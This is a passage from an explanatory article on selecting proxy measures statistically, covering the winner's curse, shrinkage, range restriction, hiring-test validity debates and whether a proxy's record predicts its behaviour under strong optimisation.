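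*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) gives a formula for how this kind of bias builds up as data arrive. Each candidate has a running total, and each new school adds a random amount, averaging zero, to every total. The selection premium is the expected rise in the highest total when the next school is added. If one candidate is far ahead, the premium is almost zero, because the leader's next step averages zero and the others are too far behind to overtake it. If several candidates are close together, the premium is positive, because whichever gains most takes the lead. The expected highest total is the sum of these premiums. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of schools, so the bias per school shrinks roughly as one over the square root, in line with Fisher's formula.

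### When some measures are better than others

Choosing among candidate measures helps only if some track learning better than others. Usually some do, so the authority is right to look for them. Suppose that the true correlations, on the transformed scale, are normally distributed with a mean of 0.310 and an SD of 0.192, equal to the standard error for 30 schools.

The estimates now vary for two reasons, true differences and sampling error. The variances add, so the estimates have an SD of √(0.192² + 0.192²) = 0.272. The winner's estimated z averages 0.310 + 1.87 × 0.272 = 0.818, which gives an r of about 0.67. Since true differences and errors contribute equally to the variation, on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is real. Its true z averages 0.310 + 0.254 = 0.564, which gives a rho of about 0.51.

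The typical candidate has a true correlation of 0.30, the truly best of the 20 has about 0.58, and the one the authority chose has 0.51. The authority has done much better than it would have by picking at random, but it still overestimates the proxy's correlation.

| Schools in the record | Winner's r if all 20 have rho = 0.30 | Winner's r if the 20 differ | Winner's rho if the 20 differ |
|---|---|---|---|
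| 30 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

As the record grows, the winner's apparent correlation falls, and its true correlation rises because the authority picks the right measure more often. With 300 schools in the record, the two are almost equal.

Smith and Winkler found the same pattern for actions. The expected disappointment is largest when the actions' true values are nearly equal, which is also when choosing the wrong one matters least. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that a simulation error in the original paper made the disappointment shrink too quickly as the true values of three actions moved apart. When neighbouring values differ by one SD of the estimation error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, and the decision maker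 picks the best action 73% of the time. When they differ by three SDs, the disappointment is 0.07 and the decision maker picks the best action 98% of the time.

### What the curse does to the gain from optimisation

Suppose the authority adopts the measure with an observed correlation of 0.67 and a true correlation of 0.51. It tries ten textbooks in ten similar schools and keeps the one with the highest score. If results vary between textbooks as they do between schools, the winning score averages 1.54 SD above the mean. Taken at face value, that score implies a gain in learning of about 1.5 SD. The regression line with r = 0.67 predicts 1.0 SD, and the actual gain is about 0.8 SD. The regression corrects most of the optimizer's curse by lowering the estimate from 1.5 to 1.0, and the remaining drop to 0.8 is due to the winner's curse.

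The authority whose adopted measure showed r = 0.6 in 30 schools expected learning to rise by 1.2 SD when scores reached the edge of its recorded range, and by 3.6 SD when they reached 6 SD. If its candidate measures varied as in the last example, the true correlation is more likely to be about 0.46. The gains would then be 0.9 and 2.8 SD, assuming as before that the relationship stays linear beyond the recorded range. The winner's curse therefore reduces the expected gain by about a quarter at every point, but the gain is still positive and still grows as scores rise.

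The winner's curse alone makes optimisation harmful only if the adopted measure's true correlation with learning is negative, which is rare among winners. Suppose a bad set of 20 candidates has true correlations centred on zero, so that half are negative, and sampling error is as large as the true differences. The winner's true correlation is then negative only one time in 21. With the better candidates in the last example, a measure with an observed correlation of 0.6 would have a negative true correlation only about once in 10,000 cases.

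The curse can still contribute to harm indirectly. Pushing the score has drawbacks, such as taking time from other lessons. If the drawbacks of each extra SD of score are equivalent to losing 0.55 SD of learning, the push looks worthwhile at a correlation of 0.67 but is a net loss at 0.51. An inflated correlation can also weaken the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, because it makes the angle between proxy and goal look too small. Where the correlation equals the cosine of that angle, 0.67 implies 48 degrees and 0.51 implies 59. A designer who sets the bound at 48 degrees may therefore keep optimising after the goal has begun to fall. The geometry of the problem causes that decline, and the curse only makes the designer slower to stop.

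A fixed-proxy model can allow for most of the winner's curse by starting with a lower correlation. Leaving out the selection step would then be a minor fault, unless a high correlation in the observed data also helped predict how the proxy behaves outside that data.

### Highly cited biomarkers

Medical research provides a large test of whether impressive associations hold up. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body, such as a protein in the blood or a gene variant, that may predict disease or response to treatment. Ioannidis and Panagiotou (2011), in *Comparison of Effect Sizes Associated With Biomarkers*, searched 24 leading journals for biomarker studies that had more than 400 citations and reported a relative risk in the abstract. A relative risk of 2 means that the outcome is twice as common in people with the marker. The search found 35 such studies, published between 1991 and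 2006, for which a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) had examined the same association. Ioannidis and Panagiotou compared each cited result with the results of the meta-analysis and the largest single study.

The cited study found a stronger effect than the largest study in 30 of the 35 comparisons. In three others the cited study was itself the largest, and in the remaining two the largest study found the stronger effect. The meta-analysis found a smaller effect than the cited study in 29 of 35 cases. The cited studies had a median of 518 participants, compared with 1,820 in the largest studies. One cited study, with 150 participants, found that high blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine raised the risk of vascular disease almost 28-fold, with a confidence interval from 3 to 240. The largest study found a relative risk of 1.29, and the meta-analysis found 1.58.

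This resembles the winner's curse, with readers and editors doing the choosing. Most of the cited results were individually compatible with the later ones, and only nine differed from the largest study's result by more than chance would explain. The exaggeration shows mainly in the consistent direction of the differences. About half of the cited studies appeared more than two years after research on the association began, and their results were exaggerated too. The largest studies that were not themselves the cited ones had a median of only 79 citations.

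In one exception, a highly cited study found that penicillin resistance did not increase deaths from pneumococcal pneumonia, while the meta-analysis found a relative risk of 1.37. Ioannidis and Panagiotou suggest that the study attracted attention because its negative result was surprising. Readers had again selected an extreme estimate, this time a low one.

The 35 comparisons do not isolate the winner's curse. Ioannidis and Panagiotou also blame selective reporting, in which researchers look for significant results and publish those. Large studies can also understate an association if they measure the biomarker less carefully. And nobody in these studies adopted a biomarker as a proxy and then optimized for it. Still, the results are close to those of the calculation in which candidates differ. In the meta-analyses, 32 of the 35 associations were statistically significant, which suggests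 that most were real but weaker than the famous studies reported. Only 15 were significant in the largest studies, however, so fewer may be real. Published predictors of stock returns also tend to weaken later, but trading on them after publication may be another cause.

### Fresh data, cross-validation and shrinkage

The curse persists when people use the same data to choose and to evaluate. In *False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani and colleagues (2026) criticise studies that use one statistical model both to pick decisions and to estimate how well they will work. The model's errors then go uncorrected, and it often predicts large improvements where none exist. They surveyed recent papers in *Management Science* and argue that many give plausible-sounding but inadequate reasons for doing this.

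The most direct remedy is for the authority to measure learning in 30 more schools and recompute the correlation for the winner alone. The new estimate is not biased upwards, because those schools played no part in the choice. It is still imprecise, since for a true correlation of 0.51 it would fall between about 0.18 and 0.74 in 95% of samples. If the result disappoints and the authority tests its second and third choices on the same schools until one does well, the estimate for the proxy it settles on will again be biased upwards.

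Because fresh data on the goal are expensive, the authority could instead split its 30 schools, using 15 to choose a proxy and 15 to check it. In the example with differing candidates, the winner would then show a correlation of about 0.74 in the first half, but its true correlation would be about 0.47, slightly lower than the 0.51 without the split. In return, the second half would give an estimate that selection hasn't inflated. But that estimate could easily fall anywhere between −0.06 and 0.79, so it would tell the authority little.

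*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) recommends cross-validation, which uses the data more fully. The authority divides its schools into, say, five groups. It chooses the best measure using four of the groups, checks that measure on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has served once as the check. The average result estimates how well choosing the best of 20 measures works with slightly less data. The authority has to choose again in each round. If it instead computes a cross-validated figure for every measure and adopts the measure with the highest, that figure is inflated too, because it was selected as the highest of 20 noisy estimates.

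The third remedy, shrinkage, requires no new data. It moves each estimate towards the average of all candidates, and moves it further when the estimate is noisier. On Fisher's scale,

shrunk z = average + w × (z − average), with w = spread²/(spread² + error²)

where the spread is the SD of the true values and the error is the standard error. In the example the two are equal, so w is ½, and the winner's 0.67 shrinks to 0.51, its true value on average. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments of this kind for the optimizer's curse and described them as "disciplined skepticism". *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a blog post, recalls a paper with much the same content that appeared a year after theirs, and both papers used hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the average and spread along with the individual values.

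Shrinkage depends on a good estimate of how much the true correlations vary. If the authority thinks their standard deviation is twice its actual value, w becomes 0.8 and the winner shrinks only to 0.61. With 20 candidates and 30 schools, the data give only a rough estimate. The variance of the true correlations is 0.037 in the example, but an estimate of it would have a standard error of about 0.024.

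Shrinkage also doesn't change which measure the authority would choose if every candidate has the same amount of data, because it keeps them in the same order. It helps with the choice when the amounts differ. A correlation of 0.67 in 30 schools shrinks to 0.51, while one of 0.60 in 300 schools shrinks only to 0.58, so the authority should prefer the second measure.

All three remedies estimate the correlation among schools like those in the record. They leave open how the measure behaves beyond it.

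### Proxy metrics chosen from past online experiments

Technology companies choose proxies statistically and on a large scale. They test a product change with an A/B test, in which they show the change to a random group of users and compare them with a control group. The outcomes they care about, such as whether people still use the service months later, are noisy and slow to measure, so they decide using a faster metric. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) uses 307 past A/B tests of an industrial recommendation system. Each past experiment here corresponds to a school, and the data are its estimated effects on the candidate metrics and on the long-term goal.

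They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true effect on the goal. This equals the correlation between the two true effects divided by √(1 + noise), where "noise" is the variance of the error in the proxy's measured effect divided by the variance of its true effects. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose metric A's true effects have a correlation of 0.8 with the true effects on the goal, and metric B's have a correlation of 0.5. If the noise is 8 for A and 1 for B, their qualities are 0.27 and 0.35, so B is better. With ten times as many users, the noise falls to a tenth and the qualities become 0.60 and 0.48, so A is better.

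Because the company measures proxy and goal on the same users, the raw correlation across past experiments partly reflects shared errors, a problem absent from the school example. If the group that sees a change happens to contain unusually keen users, both metrics rise even if the change did nothing. The errors in the two measured effects therefore tend to move together, and the observed covariance is the covariance of the true effects plus that of the errors. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the errors in many of their metrics had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the goal.

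They illustrate the problem with deliberately exaggerated artificial data. The true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the errors have a correlation of 0.7, and the errors have twice the variance of the true effects, so the correlation in the measured effects is (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/3, or about 0.53. Unlike the winner's curse, this inflation affects even a single metric named in advance, and running more experiments of the same size does not reduce it. It would also appear in fresh experiments, unless the company measured the proxy on some users and the goal on others.

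Tripuraneni and colleagues remove the shared error with a hierarchical model. They treat the true effects in all experiments as draws from one distribution, estimate the size of the errors from the variation among users within each experiment, and find the correlation between the true effects that best explains the data. They then combine three metrics into a weighted average, choosing the weights that maximize its estimated quality.

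They checked the method by cross-validation in four groups. The combined proxy had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an older way of combining the same metrics and 0.258 for the best single metric. A second test counts how often the proxy and the goal lead to the same decision and subtracts the cases where they lead to opposite ones. The combined proxy scored 0.666 on this test, compared with 0.611 for the older combination.

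The improvement is modest, and the second test uses the noisy measured effect on the goal because nobody observes the true effect. The researchers picked the three metrics by hand, using expert opinion, before the comparison began. This keeps the winner's curse small within the study, but the comparison leaves out any earlier selection. The method also assumes that new experiments come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge that it may do badly where conditions change a lot.

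### Whether shared error helps to rank candidates

Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, argues that removing the shared error can lead a company to choose a worse proxy. The study used 262 experiments at the online retailer Zalando and 69 metrics. The metrics were candidate proxies for profit during each experiment and the four weeks after it.

Two metrics that are strongly related among individual customers have strongly related errors, and they may also respond alike to changes in the product. Suppose the true effects of metric A have a covariance of 1.0 with the goal's, those of metric B have 0.8, and shared error adds 1.0 for A and 0.4 for B. The observed covariances are then 2.0 and 1.2, which rank the metrics correctly with a gap of 0.8. Subtracting the shared error exactly leaves the correct values, 1.0 and 0.8, but they are only 0.2 apart. The uncertainty from having few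 experiments is as large as before, so the company would need 16 times as many experiments to rank A and B as reliably as it did without the correction.

To test whether real shared error is informative in this way, Provenzano split the customers in each experiment into two random halves and compared the effect on the proxy in one half with the effect on the goal in the other. No customer counts towards both, so the errors are independent. The ranking of candidates by this measure had a correlation of 0.65 with their ranking by shared error alone.

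Simulations based on the same data, in which the right order is known, showed that removing the shared error can make the ranking of metrics less accurate. With 262 experiments, the uncorrected correlation put a random pair of metrics in the right order 82% of the time. A method that removed all the shared error was right 64% of the time, even though the simulation supplied the exact amount to remove. The best method, which was right 85% of the time, corrected for noise in the proxy but left the shared error in. With unlimited experiments, removing all the shared error would give the right order every time, compared with 91% of the time for the uncorrected correlation.

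A further test on real experiments not used in the ranking put the methods in nearly the same order as the simulation did, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant. The data were also unusually noisy, with only about 10% of the variation in measured effects on profit reflecting true effects. Because a few experiments dominated, the 262 experiments carried about as much information for the typical metric as ten equally weighted ones. Using 262 in Fisher's formula would therefore greatly understate the winner's curse.

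Provenzano's result is compatible with that of Tripuraneni and colleagues, because ranking proxies and estimating how good the winner is are separate tasks. Inflated correlations can put the candidates in the right order and still be bad forecasts. When Provenzano used the same customers to make the decision and to measure its payoff, the uncorrected method appeared to earn a reward of 0.562. With separate customers, it earned 0.249. A company could rank its candidates by raw correlation, then estimate the winner's value using separate groups of customers in experiments that it had not used for the ranking.

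It is uncertain how far the ranking result extends beyond Zalando. Of the 69 candidates, 55 were combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. Among those 14, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.50, with an interval that included zero. Provenzano had also chosen 20 of the combinations partly for their raw correlation with the goal in nearly the same data. Without those 20, the correlation between the rankings was still 0.63, but the uncorrected method did worse on the held-out experiments.

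At other companies, shared error may instead favour the wrong metric, and removing it would then improve the choice. Researchers at Netflix motivated their correction with the example of clickbait. Customers who click more also buy more, so the errors in clicks and purchases rise and fall together, but a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases.

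## What a correlation measured over a narrow range shows

A correlation depends on how much the proxy varied in the data as well as on how closely the goal follows it, even with unlimited data and no shared error. A test score can have a correlation of 0.70 with learning across all schools and 0.37 among the top-scoring tenth, although an extra point on the test goes with the same extra learning in both groups. Statisticians call this range restriction. It can make a working proxy look broken after optimisation and lead people to reject a good proxy before optimisation starts.

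### The top tenth of schools

Suppose score and learning are jointly normal, each measured in SDs, with a true correlation of 0.70. Average learning then rises by 0.70 SDs for each extra SD of score. Schools with the same score still differ in learning, with an SD of √(1 − 0.70²), or 0.714.

Now the authority keeps only the top 10% of schools by score. Their scores have an SD of just 0.411. The slope is still 0.70 and the scatter around the line is still 0.714, but the differences in score now go with differences in learning of only 0.70 × 0.411 = 0.288. The correlation among these schools is therefore

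0.288/√(0.288² + 0.714²) = 0.37

The score accounts for 49% of the variation in learning across all schools and 14% within the top tenth by score. Yet the schools in the top tenth average 1.23 SD above the mean in learning, exactly what the line fitted to all schools predicts from their scores. The lower correlation is no evidence against the proxy, as in the benign case that Majka and El-Mhamdi describe.

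A correlation can also stay the same when the proxy rises and the target doesn't. If more generous marking adds 1 SD to every school's score, for example, the correlation and the slope both stay at 0.70. The old line then predicts 0.70 SD more learning for every school, although learning hasn't changed.

Comparing learning with the old line's prediction is therefore more informative than recomputing the correlation. The average is also easier to check than the slope. With 30 schools from the top tenth, the standard error of average learning is about 0.14, while that of the slope within the group is about 0.32 because the scores are so close together.

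### Thorndike's correction

If range restriction lowers a correlation by a predictable amount, one can reverse the calculation. The psychologist Robert Thorndike set out several such corrections in 1949, building on work by Karl Pearson from 1903. The one known as Case II, as R Documentation's *Correct correlations for restriction of range* gives it, is

R = (r × S/s)/√(1 − r² + r² × S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation in the restricted group, R is the estimated correlation in the full group, and s and S are the proxy's SDs in the restricted and full groups. With r = 0.37, s = 0.411 and S = 1, the formula gives R = 0.70. Equivalently, r/√(1 − r²) grows in proportion to the proxy's SD.

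The derivation assumes that the goal follows the proxy in a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991), correlations and slopes are sensitive to departures from both conditions, and selection can magnify the problem. But Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can hold even for some curved relations with uneven scatter. It requires only that the ratio of the best-fitting slope to the typical scatter be the same in the selected group and the full group, so a change in scatter can offset a change in slope. Nobody can check this without data from the full group.

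Case II also assumes that people selected the restricted group only by its proxy scores. Le and Schmidt (2006) describe it as by far the most widely used correction, but appropriate only for such direct selection. American college admissions show how this assumption can fail. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, cite data from 174 colleges, which offered places to 62% of applicants on average. If offers had depended only on the SAT, a standardised admissions test, the SD of applicants' scores would have been about 1.54 times that of enrolled students' scores. The actual ratio was 1.2, because colleges also consider other things. Case II would correct a correlation of 0.30 among enrolled students to 0.44 with the assumed ratio, but to 0.35 with the actual one.

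The correction also magnifies sampling error. If the authority had only 30 schools, all from the top tenth, the corrected correlation could easily be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.90.

### Measures that happened to vary little

Range restriction affects the selection step whenever some candidate measures varied less in the record than others. Suppose reading test scores and attendance each correlate at 0.60 with learning across all schools, and at 0.30 with each other. The schools the authority followed had all joined a scheme that required good attendance, so attendance varied only half as much among them as it does elsewhere. Its correlation with learning in the record is then about 0.35. The reading test's correlation falls only to about 0.56, because the scheme narrowed the differences in reading and learning just a little.

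The two measures are equally good predictors across all schools, but the authority would prefer the reading test about 85% of the time with 30 schools in the record, and almost every time with 300. More data of the same kind reduce the winner's curse but make this mistake more likely. Shrinkage doesn't help if it pulls every estimate towards the same average, because the reading test still has the higher estimate.

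The Case II correction would raise the correlation for attendance back to 0.60 if the authority knows how much attendance varies outside the scheme. The authority would also have to correct the reading test's correlation for the indirect effect, or it would slightly overrate attendance.

Whether the low correlation is misleading depends on what the authority plans to do. If attendance varies little across all the schools, choosing schools by their attendance will gain little, and the low correlation correctly reflects this. If the authority plans to raise attendance, how much it varied in the past matters less than how much learning rises with each extra day (the slope) and how many days the authority can add. The correlation depends on both the slope and the past variation, but the authority may be able to raise attendance beyond its past range. The slope is a guide to the effect of raising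 attendance only if attendance causes learning.

### A bend that the correlation hides

Equal correlations can also conceal relations of different shapes. Let x be a school's score in SDs, with a standard normal distribution, and suppose that

learning = x − 0.1x² + noise

where the noise has an SD of 1. For comparison, let a second measure follow a straight line, with learning = x + noise.

The covariance between x and learning is 1 in both cases, because x and x² are uncorrelated when x is symmetric around zero. The squared term adds only 0.02 to the variance of learning. The correlation is therefore 1/√2.02, or about 0.704, compared with 1/√2, or about 0.707, for the straight line. If an authority with 30 schools chose between two such measures by correlation, it would pick the bent one about 49% of the time.

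The two measures differ greatly when scores are pushed far up. On the curve, average learning peaks at 2.5 when x = 5, then falls to zero at x = 10. At x = 6, the score to which the authority in the earlier example pushed its schools, average learning is 6 on the straight line and 2.4 on the curve. A regression line fitted to records from the bent measure would predict about 5.9 at that score. Within the range of the records, the same line is nearly right. At x = 2 it predicts 1.9, and the true average is 1.6.

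The records contain evidence of this bend. The slope of the best-fitting line is about 1.22 among schools with below-average scores, 0.78 among those above average and 0.59 in the top tenth. The correlation in the top tenth is about 0.24. Range restriction alone would have reduced it from 0.707 only to 0.38, so the additional drop is a real sign of trouble. Because the relationship is not a straight line, applying Case II to the 0.24 gives 0.51 for the full range, well short of the true 0.704.

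The most efficient way to detect the bend is to regress on both x and x². The coefficient on x² is −0.1, and its standard error with n schools is about 1/√(2n). With 200 schools the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate is on average two standard errors from zero, which gives a roughly even chance of detecting the bend at the usual significance level. The chance is about one in ten with 30 schools and rises to 80% with about 400.

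Distinguishing a correlation of 0.704 from one of 0.707 with the same confidence as in the 200-school case would take roughly 80,000 schools, even if we knew the straight line's correlation exactly. In practice we wouldn't, because the amount of noise is also unknown. A straight line with slightly more noise also has a correlation of exactly 0.704, so nobody could detect the curve from the overall correlation alone, however much data they had.

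A narrow range makes the bend much harder to find. If the scores in the record varied only half as much, detecting the squared term would take 16 times as many schools, or about 3,200 instead of 200. The authority could reduce the number by choosing to follow schools with very high and very low scores. If a quarter of the schools were at −2, half at 0 and a quarter at 2, about 100 would be enough.

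The authority could also detect a bend without knowing where learning peaks. With 200 schools, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from about −0.2 to 0. At −0.2, learning would peak at a score of 2.5, just above the typical highest score in a 30-school record, and at 0 it would never peak. The authority would have a reason to proceed carefully but no reliable way to decide where to stop.

None of this helps if the bend starts outside the data. Suppose learning rises in a straight line up to x = 3 and falls after that. Only about one school in 740 scores above 3, and a record of 30 schools has a 4% chance of including one. Below 3, the data look exactly as they would if the line never bent, so adding a squared term or sampling more schools from the same range won't distinguish the two cases. Any prediction about scores above 3 has to be based on something other than the fit.

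### The dispute over hiring tests

Personnel psychologists have argued about range restriction for decades, because employers face the problem whenever they evaluate a hiring test. In this field, a test's validity is its correlation with later job performance. Employers want to know the validity among applicants but can observe performance only among the people they hired. Researchers therefore correct the observed correlation for range restriction and for the unreliability of supervisors' ratings, the usual measure of performance.

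In a widely used 1998 summary, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter gave cognitive ability tests a validity of 0.51, a figure from Hunter's 1983 analysis of the General Aptitude Test Battery, an American government test. The average observed correlation was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised it to 0.36, and then correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues argue that the range restriction correction was a mistake and that similar mistakes affected most of the methods in the summary.

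If an employer hires the top half of applicants by test score alone, the standard deviation of scores among those hired is only 0.60 of its value among applicants. But in about 80% of validity studies, researchers tested existing employees who had been hired by some other method, such as an interview. Hiring by interview narrows the spread of test scores only to the extent that the interview and the test agree. If the two have a correlation of 0.5 and the employer hires the top 30% by interview, the variance of interview ratings falls by about 73%. The variance of test scores falls by only 0.5² × 73%, or 18%, which leaves their standard deviation at about 0.90 of its value among applicants.

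Meta-analyses of these studies usually had figures for the loss of spread only from studies of applicants, but applied the resulting large correction to every study. In a European meta-analysis of ability tests, for example, 78% of the studies covered existing employees, and the correction for range restriction raised the estimated correlation from 0.40 to 0.62.

Sackett and colleagues made no correction where they found no credible information about the spread among applicants. They admit that this may slightly underestimate validity, but prefer that to a large overestimate. Their revised figures for some common methods are as follows.

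| Hiring method | Validity in the 1998 summary | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Not all the changes are due to range restriction, since several revised figures also use newer studies. Still, an employer using the revised figures to pick the single best method would now choose structured interviews instead of work samples. Sackett and colleagues also tried applying the largest indirect correction they considered plausible as an average to every method. This would raise the figure for structured interviews to 0.45 and the figure for ability tests to 0.34, leaving structured interviews first. Corrections can change the ranking substantially only if their sizes differ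 between methods.

*Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) challenged the advice against correcting studies of existing employees for range restriction. The disagreement is mainly about how often such studies involve substantial restriction, which could happen if the employer had originally used a very similar test to hire those employees. Other critics pointed out that studies of applicants and employees report similar validities, and inferred that both groups must have lost about the same amount of spread.

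In *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (2023), Sackett, Berry and colleagues respond that the comparison mixes two kinds of applicant study. A 1984 meta-analysis found that ability tests had an average validity of 0.34 among existing employees, 0.30 among applicants when the employer ignored the test, and 0.26 among applicants when the employer used it to hire. The last figure is the lowest, as range restriction would predict, though other differences between the studies may also have contributed.

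Nobody directly measured how widely applicants' scores on the government test varied, and estimates differ. Hunter estimated that the SD among employees was 0.67 of its value among applicants. For studies of existing employees, a ratio that low would require something like an earlier hiring method that correlated 0.8 with the test, and employers who hired only one applicant in 20. A later reanalysis of the same test's reports put the ratio at 0.77, and Sackett and colleagues adjust this to 0.86 because applicants for a particular job vary less than the workforce as a whole. In a newer set of studies, covering about 38,000 people, the estimated SD among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees. Applied to a validity of 0.32, the revised figure for the older studies before any range correction, Case II gives 0.45, 0.40, 0.37 and 0.34 for these four estimates.

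Later work supports part of the criticism of the old corrections. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, trace some overcorrection to using national norms instead of the spread among recent local applicants. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) reports a validity of 0.22 for ability tests in data from this century, but validity could also be lower in newer data because jobs have changed.

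Leaving out the correction is an assumption too, since it treats employees as if they varied as much as applicants. This matters most when comparing hiring methods. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) uses simulations to argue that leaving out the correction to be cautious biases such comparisons. It recommends thoughtful corrections for all the methods, with checks on how much the results depend on the assumptions. This is sound advice for choosing among candidate proxies, because that choice depends more on their order than on their exact values.

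Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, objects more broadly that using corrected validities for hiring is dubious. Sackett and colleagues reply that an employer has to choose among applicants, so validity among applicants is what matters. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, question the measure of job performance. They note that ability tests predict how well people shoot a handgun better than they predict supervisors' ratings of overall performance, which suggests that the ratings may be a poor measure. If so, even a perfect correction for range would only show how well one proxy predicts another.

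## What a good record within the range implies beyond it

Suppose the authority has corrected for the winner's curse and for range restriction. It now knows fairly well how its chosen test tracks learning among schools that score up to 2 SD above average, and it wants to push scores to 6. An argument about selection explains why even an excellent record leaves the result uncertain:

1. The authority adopts the measure with the highest correlation in the observed range.
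2. A measure's behaviour at higher scores can affect that choice only through something that also raises or lowers its correlation within the range.
3. Choosing by correlation therefore favours measures that behave well beyond the range only to the extent that, across the candidates, good behaviour inside and good behaviour outside go together.
4. One measure's correlation within the range does not reveal how strongly they go together.

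It follows that the sample correlation alone cannot tell the authority how the proxy will behave under strong optimisation.

Premise 1 is a simplification, because people also think about why a measure might work. In a sample of mixed ages, taller pupils read better, but no committee would adopt height as a measure of reading. Such judgement may well be informative about high scores, but it is evidence in addition to the correlation. Premise 4 holds because the correlation describes only one measure over one range, while the question is about many measures over two ranges.

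This conclusion does not imply that the proxy will fail at 6. The adopted measure may still be much safer than the rejected ones. Whether it is depends on a quantity that fixed-proxy models leave out.

### Carry-over

A measure's inside slope is the extra learning per extra SD of score within the observed range. When learning and score are both in SDs, this slope equals their true correlation. The outside slope is the average extra learning per extra SD of score between 2 and 6 SDs. Carry-over is the correlation between inside and outside slopes across the candidate measures. It is zero if the inside slope doesn't help predict the outside slope, and negative if measures with higher inside slopes tend to have lower outside slopes.

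Simple regression then gives the expected outside slope of the adopted measure:

expected outside slope = average outside slope + carry-over × spread × lead

The spread is the SD of the outside slopes across the candidates. The lead is how many SDs the winner's inside slope is above the average inside slope.

When the authority chose among 20 differing candidates using 30 schools, the winner's true inside slope was 0.51, about 1.3 SD above average, so expected learning at a score of 2 is about 1.0 SD. Suppose outside slopes average zero with an SD of 0.2. With a carry-over of 0.5, the winner's expected outside slope is 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.13, so raising scores from 2 to 6 adds about 0.5 SD of learning on average. If the slopes are normally distributed, the winner's outside slope varies around 0.13 with an SD of 0.2 × √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.17. It is negative about 22% of the time, and in those cases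 the same increase in scores reduces learning.

| Carry-over | Learning at 6 if outside slopes average 0 | Chance that pushing past 2 does harm | Learning at 6 if outside slopes average 0.3 | Chance that pushing past 2 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% | 2.2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% | 2.7 | 0.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.3% | 3.2 | almost 0% |

The result depends heavily on the average slope outside the range. Raising that average from 0 to 0.3, the typical candidate's slope inside the range, adds 1.2 SD of learning at any level of carry-over, while raising carry-over from 0 to 0.9 adds a little less than 1 SD. If outside slopes average −0.3, pushing the proxy past 2 does harm about three times in four, even with a carry-over of 0.9. The data from the 30 schools provide no direct evidence about this average.

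Extending the regression line to 6 gives 0.51 × 6, or about 3.1 SD of learning. Doing this for whichever measure wins assumes that every candidate keeps its inside slope, which means a carry-over of 1 and the same average and spread outside as inside. That may be reasonable for some lists of measures, but it is a strong assumption to leave unstated.

The authority doesn't know the winner's lead exactly either. For a winner with a sample correlation of 0.67 in 30 schools, the lead is 1.3 on average but could easily be 0.6 or 2.0. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the chance of harm from 0.3% to about 6% when carry-over is 0.9 and outside slopes average zero. When carry-over is 0.5, the chance rises only from 22% to 24%. Data from more schools of the same kind would therefore reduce the risk substantially only if carry-over is high.

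### Where carry-over comes from

The simplest source of carry-over is smoothness. If the relation between score and learning changes gradually, a measure that works well just below 2 will probably work well just above it, but this is a much weaker reason to trust the measure far above 2. Suppose a measure's slope drifts as scores rise, so that the correlation between its slopes at two scores halves with each SD between them. If we take the slope at the edge of the range as the inside slope, carry-over is about 0.80 for a push from 2 to 3, 0.49 for a push to 6 and 0.33 for a push to 10.

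A correlation can hold beyond the observed range if a shared mechanism produces it. If a test tracks learning because pupils need to understand the material to answer its questions, and they still need to at higher scores, distance from the data matters less. But a measure can match the goal inside the range without any such mechanism. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) illustrates this with models that had to learn abstract rules. In some training data, particular tokens (the units of text a model processes) always filled particular roles in a rule, so a model could succeed by memorising which token went where. The experiments then reversed those assignments. Models trained on a small vocabulary with fixed assignments failed, while models trained on a larger vocabulary did well however strongly the training data had tied tokens to roles.

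More varied training data made memorised associations less useful and favoured the rule. Varied records could help the authority in the same way. If its schools differ in how they teach, how they prepare pupils for tests and whom they admit, the authority is less likely to choose a measure that depends on one peculiarity of the system.

The third source is a causal bottleneck, where every available way of raising the score also raises learning. Having an outside examiner question pupils at length on unfamiliar problems comes close to this. Measuring attendance does not, because a school can fill its classrooms without teaching anything.

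A bottleneck raises carry-over only if measures with one also tend to correlate better inside the range. Suppose half the candidates have a bottleneck and an outside slope of 0.2, while the other half have none and an outside slope of −0.2. The outside slopes still have an average of zero and a spread of 0.2, as before. Carry-over then equals half the difference between the two groups' average inside slopes, divided by the spread of all the inside slopes. If both groups correlate equally well with learning in the record, carry-over is zero, and choosing by correlation doesn't help find the measures with a bottleneck.

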